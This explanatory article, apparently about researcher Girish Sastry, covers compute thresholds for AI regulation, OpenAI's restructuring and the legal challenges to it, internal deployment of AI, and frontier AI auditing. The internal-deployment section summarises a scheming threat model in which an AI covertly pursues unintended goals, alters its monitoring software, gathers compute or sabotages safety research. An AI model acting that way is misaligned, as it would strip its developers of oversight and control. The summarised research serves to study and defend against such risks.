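Better algorithms let a developer reach the same level of capability with fewer operations, so any fixed threshold catches less over time. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If a capability needs *C*₀ operations today, then after *t* years it needs:

*C*(*t*) = *C*₀ / 6<sup>*t*</sup>

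A capability that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need about 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two, well below even the European threshold. Lowering a threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ would offset only about 15 months of progress at this rate.

The example probably overstates how quickly small developers benefit. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements work best at large scale. In an illustration with invented numbers, one technique reduces the computation needed by a factor of four in a run of 10²⁵ operations but by a factor of only 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰. A sixfold gain for a leading company may therefore be smaller for someone with a modest budget.

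Sastry and colleagues accepted that existing capabilities become cheaper to reproduce over time, but argued that the most capable models of the day still need the most compute, so a few large developers will reach each new level first. Controls on compute would then delay the spread of a dangerous capability rather than prevent it. Society could use the delay, and the larger computers that remain under control, to build defences. They conceded that this does not work for specialised models that are dangerous at low compute. AlphaFold 2, a specialised model that predicts the shapes of proteins, needed fewer than 10²³ operations to train.

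New figures from Anthropic make that answer harder to rely on. Kaplan (2026) published data on the company's training in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said some of these models advanced the frontier, as reported in IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). For comparison, 4.1-fold annual growth from GPT-4's 2 × 10²⁵ operations in early 2023 would have reached more than 10²⁷ by early 2026.

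backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called this "really bad news" for international agreements that depend on verifying compute, because dangerous training might soon fit on clusters that nobody monitors. Another commenter, Vladimir_Nesov, replied that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's very largest models to have used more. That is a fair correction, but it doesn't rescue the 10²⁶ threshold. If some frontier models fall below the line, a regulator who looks only at that line will miss them.

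McCandlish drew much the same conclusion. Anthropic had treated 10²⁶ as a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. He also wants regulators to consider what models can do and how fast AI is speeding up research.

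Developers could measure a model's pretraining loss, which is its error in predicting text after the first stage of training. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI has proposed that developers set common limits based partly on loss, and wait at each limit until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to continue. Loss reflects better algorithms as well as more compute. But as Kaplan points out, it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model skills such as writing code and solving science problems.

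The case for watching large clusters is stronger than the case for any particular threshold. A company may train its final model with modest compute after using far more on experiments, and it needs additional compute to serve customers. The Claude figures cover individual models and do not show that a small organisation could have developed them.

### Training over many sites, and compute used after training

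Developers might also avoid attention by dividing a training run among several smaller data centres. The cluster rule in the 2023 executive order, for example, applied to a single data centre, so a company could have spread its chips over ten data centres and kept each below 10²⁰ operations a second. The run would still have counted towards the order's 10²⁶-operation threshold, but the government would have had to rely more on the company's own report.

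Sastry and colleagues accepted that better methods for training across sites would make compute harder to govern, but argued that a frontier run would still need enormous resources, however the developer divided them. The chips must come from the same few suppliers, so a registry of chip sales could reveal a developer's large total even if no single site stood out. No such registry existed, and they thought its effects on privacy needed study before governments built one.

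A threshold for training compute also leaves out the compute that models use when they run. Sastry and colleagues cite estimates from Nvidia and Amazon's cloud business that this accounts for 80% to 90% of AI computing. It can substitute for training, because a developer can run a smaller model many times and choose the best answer, which sometimes matches the performance of a larger model.

Regulators could instead ask companies to account for all their compute. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each AI company record the chip-hours and purpose of every job on its chips and publish the totals, so that outsiders could see whether it had kept an agreement to slow down. In their example, research to make models more capable takes 66% of a company's compute without limits and 20% under such an agreement, with 51% then going to customers. They concede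 that their basic method is not robust enough against a company that is trying to cheat, but estimate that further checks could limit the error to about 6%.

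## Work and public positions since leaving OpenAI

Sastry's public work since leaving OpenAI is mostly about how outsiders can find out what an AI company is doing and hold it to its promises. A January 2026 paper on auditing, the latest dated source for Sastry's current role, lists Sastry as independent, as does an undated page at MATS, where Sastry is a mentor.

### Nonprofit control of OpenAI

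OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity whose legal purpose was to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity". By 2019 it needed more money than donors would give, so it created a company that could take investment and put the charity's board in charge of it, an arrangement known as nonprofit control. The open letter *Not for Private Gain* describes other safeguards that accompanied this arrangement. OpenAI capped investors' profits and assigned anything above the cap to the charity, which would also govern any AGI. Its charter promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and help it.

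In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the charity's control of the company, which would become a public benefit corporation and run the business itself. Directors of such a corporation must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. The charity would own shares and pay for work in health care, education and science.

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, was already suing it for betraying its nonprofit mission. On 11 April 2025, Sastry and eleven other former employees asked the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, to accept an amicus brief, in which people outside a case offer the court information or arguments. Goldman (2025), in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*, named all twelve, including Sastry's early co-author William Saunders. Most of them had worked on AI safety or policy.

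The group argued that the charity's control of OpenAI was a major reason they had joined. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them* reports that OpenAI had used this control in recruiting, and that some people had turned down Google or Anthropic because of it. Giving up that control "would fundamentally violate its mission", they wrote in a passage NBC San Diego quoted. Their clearest example was the charter's promise to help a rival. They argued that shareholders would want the company to race ahead instead, even if that meant cutting corners on safety.

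The harshest claims in the filing came from Todor Markov, who had since moved to Anthropic. In a separate declaration, he called OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, "a person of low integrity" and the charter a "smoke screen". Nothing suggests that Sastry wrote or endorsed that declaration. Markov worked for a competitor, but he also held OpenAI shares and told Goldman that he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won.

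OpenAI replied that its nonprofit "isn't going anywhere" and that Anthropic and xAI were already public benefit corporations. This did not address the group's main point, which was about control of the company. The nonprofit could lose that control and still survive as a shareholder.

Gonzalez Rogers refused the brief when she ruled on OpenAI's motions to dismiss. She wrote that it made factual assertions and did not help her with the legal issues. At that stage a judge generally assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a legal claim, so former employees' accounts of what OpenAI had told them were of little use. She did not find that those accounts were wrong.

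### The letters to and about OpenAI

Less than two weeks after the filing, Sastry signed *Not for Private Gain*, an open letter to attorneys general Rob Bonta of California and Kathy Jennings of Delaware. OpenAI is a Delaware corporation with charitable assets in California, so both officials can enforce the charity's duty to the public and, unlike the judge, did not have to wait for a lawsuit. The signatories warned that under the proposed structure only shareholders, who have a financial reason to prefer profit, could sue the company's directors for neglecting its public purpose.

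They asked the attorneys general for two things:

- To put thirteen sets of questions to OpenAI. These included who would own AGI, whether directors would receive shares, and what had changed since May 2023, when Altman told Congress that the existing structure kept OpenAI focused on its mission.
- To stop the restructuring and keep the charity in control, with a board that had an independent majority and enough staff and money to oversee the company.

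OpenAI argued that it needed the change to compete. Its rivals could offer investors and employees ordinary shares, and its latest investors had insisted on terms that would let them withdraw funding commitments or recover their money if it did not simplify its structure. The signatories replied that the unfamiliar part of the structure was the cap on profits, and that OpenAI had never explained why addressing this required ending the charity's control. They also argued that no price could make up for losing that control, and compared the change to a nuclear safety charity selling control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other good works.

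The profit-cap argument is the better of the two because it addresses the reason OpenAI gave. The Manhattan Project comparison will mostly persuade people who already think AGI is that important. A reasonable reply to both is that a charity controlling a company that has fallen behind would have little influence over AGI. OpenAI argues in its charter that it has to be at the cutting edge to be effective.

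OpenAI changed its plan in May 2025 and announced that the charity would stay in control. It gave few details, and on 4 August more than 100 people and organisations published another open letter asking for them. Sastry was one of the former OpenAI employees who signed. The topics of the letter's seven questions included profit caps, directors' conflicts of interest and the rights to AGI, according to a summary by Encode (2025), one of the campaign groups behind it.

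### How the restructuring and the lawsuit ended

OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. In the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), Jennings announced that she would not object, and Bonta told Fortune (2025) that California would not oppose the plan in court. Both had obtained concessions first. *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by the organisers of the April letter at Not for Private Gain, compares the result with the old structure and the original proposal. Sastry did not sign it.

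| | 2019 to 2025 | December 2024 proposal | October 2025 result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| Charity's control | Manages the business | None | Appoints and can remove company directors; can block releases on safety grounds |
| Charity governs AGI | Yes | No | No |
| Promise to help a rival | Yes | Not by default | Yes |
| Charity's financial stake | About 2%, plus all profits above the cap | Roughly 9% to 19% | 26%, plus a right to more shares if their value rises tenfold in 15 years |

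The charity exercises its safety powers through a Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board. The attorneys general also get regular meetings with OpenAI and advance notice of major changes.

The organisers called this a substantial improvement on the original proposal but still contrary to OpenAI's mission. They worried most that the same people, with one exception, sat on both boards. If those directors put the company first, the charity's power to appoint and remove them is of little use. Jennings required a second separate director within a year. Shareholders can also remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months by a two-thirds vote. The right to more shares gives the charity a financial reason to favour speed over caution.

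It is hard to tell how much the letters contributed. Jennings had opened her review in October 2024, six months before the first letter, and she credited OpenAI's change of plan to pressure from her office and Bonta's. The concessions match several of the signatories' requests, but the attorneys general could have arrived at them independently.

Musk's case went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026. According to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), an advisory jury took two hours on 18 May to decide that he had sued too late, and Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict and dismissed his claims. The jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its nonprofit structure (Fortune, 2026), so the trial did not settle the former employees' argument. Musk said he would appeal, PBS reported.

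### AI systems that stay inside the company

The clearest power of OpenAI's safety committee is to stop a release, but a company can use a powerful system internally for months before releasing it, or without ever releasing it. Sastry and colleagues raised this risk briefly in the 2024 paper on compute, and *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) examines it at length. Sastry is the third of the 2025 paper's nine authors and the only one from outside Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation.

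They define internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it, and they limit the report to the most advanced general-purpose systems. They expect companies to keep more of these systems for internal use. A system that can do the work of AI researchers, who are scarce and expensive, may be worth more inside the company than on sale, and selling it would also help competitors.

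The evidence for such a trend was thin in April 2025, as they acknowledged. OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before its release, and Voice Engine for over a year. In both cases OpenAI delayed release rather than deciding to withhold the system permanently, and it described the Voice Engine delay as caution.

Internal systems may be riskier than public ones for several reasons. Researchers work with "helpful-only" models, which never refuse a request, while public models are trained to refuse harmful ones. A system that helps build its successor needs computing power and access to the company's code, and might be able to change the software that monitors it. Outsiders also test public products more, and a company's reputation suffers if those products fail. Stix and colleagues stressed that they had no public evidence of what permissions companies give their internal systems.

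They concentrated on two dangers. One was loss of control through scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. If a company used such a system for AI research, the system could help design a more capable successor, which would take over more of the research, with people checking less of the work each time. A scheming system could use its position to gain computing power or sabotage safety research. By 2025 researchers had seen some forms of scheming in controlled tests, though the models were not very good at it.

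The other danger is that very rapid progress inside one company could give a few executives enormous power before anyone outside noticed, and they could use it to undermine democratic institutions. This scenario is more speculative because it requires both a large secret lead and a group willing to exploit it.

Stix and colleagues made five recommendations to AI companies:

1. Test systems for scheming before using them internally, and extend published safety policies to cover that use.
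2. Set rules for who may use each system and under what conditions.
3. Create a team and a board to supervise internal deployment.
4. Share information about internal systems with selected staff and government agencies.
5. Plan with governments for emergencies.

The obvious weakness is that companies would be supervising themselves, and Stix and colleagues argue that companies have weaker incentives to make internal systems safe than public ones. They say they addressed companies because the report's scope was limited, and did not mean that companies were the best place to intervene. They also suggest that governments could offer access to energy and better security in return for openness.

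Existing law might cover AI systems that companies use internally. Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts in the United States and European Union, and found that in most cases "deploy" could mean more than public or commercial release. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), however, finds that most obligations still begin when a company releases a system. Both findings can be right, because even if a court reads a law broadly enough to cover internal use, a regulator still has to know that the system exists.

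### Outside auditors

Sastry had been interested in independent evaluation for some time, and had contributed to *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, the 2020 report on how developers can back up their claims. In an undated forum post, Girish_Sastry proposed a centre for predicting and evaluating AI progress. The centre would publish plain reports on how capable a given system is, point out flaws in academic evaluations, offer forecasting training to AI groups, and bring together people who disagree to work on a question. Sastry thought that not everyone doing this work had the necessary technical expertise, forecasting skill and institutional legitimacy. The proposal covered what AI systems can do, but not how companies manage them.

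*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) went further and proposed audits of whole companies. Brundage, Sastry's former team leader, published it alongside the launch of his nonprofit, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). Sastry is the seventh-named author. The paper has a disclaimer much like the one from 2020, so only Brundage necessarily endorses all of it.

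By frontier AI auditing they mean that outside experts check a leading developer's safety and security claims and compare its practices with relevant standards, using secure access to non-public information. An audit would cover four kinds of risk:

- **Misuse:** someone uses the system in a cyberattack, for example.
- **Unintended behaviour:** the system makes harmful mistakes or pursues the wrong goal.
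- **Information security:** someone steals a model or users' data.
- **Social effects:** people become addicted to AI, for example, or it makes self-harm easier.

Auditors would also look at internal deployment and at how the company makes safety decisions. Testing one model at a time would miss both.

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves.

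| Level | What the auditors can establish | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | Recommended now for all frontier AI |
| 2 | Risks across the company, with more non-public information and less reliance on its word | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| 3 | More of the company's systems and processes, with fewer assumptions | Not yet feasible |
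| 4 | That the company is not deceiving them about anything important | Not yet feasible |

Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, described the top level as "treaty grade", strong enough to support an international agreement. Level 1 is roughly what the best outside testing already achieved, so recommending it as a baseline would mainly bring other developers up to that standard, while Level 2 would be a real change. Neither level could rule out serious deception, which limits what audits can do about a company that hides its most powerful internal systems.

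Access is likely to be the main obstacle. Auditors would want to examine a model's internal workings, training and computing records, and to interview staff, but companies have trade secrets to protect and good reason to fear leaks. Brundage and colleagues suggested letting a few auditors see the most sensitive material on site under strict confidentiality agreements, or having an AI system summarise it for them. Financial auditors already work with confidential information. But AI companies had no general legal duty to let safety auditors in, and Brundage told Kahn that they "kind of write their own rules". He hoped that insurers, investors and large customers would demand audits.

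Audits are also expensive. An AI system can change so quickly that an audit is partly out of date within days or weeks, so the paper recommends continuous automated monitoring as well as periodic reviews. Few people have the right mix of technical and governance skills, and the companies they would audit can pay them very well. Brundage's answer was to build teams from accounting firms, cybersecurity companies, safety nonprofits and universities.

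It is harder for auditors to be independent when the companies they audit pay them, because they have a reason to keep those companies happy. Brundage and colleagues called for auditors to disclose their financial ties, for waiting periods when people move between AI companies and auditing, and for research into other ways to pay auditors. They also want an official body to oversee auditors, modelled on the one that supervises accounting firms in the United States. AVERI does not plan to conduct audits, which avoids the most direct conflict of interest. But one of its donors, the AI Underwriting Company, sells insurance for AI and writes standards that auditors could check compliance with, and two of the paper's authors work there.
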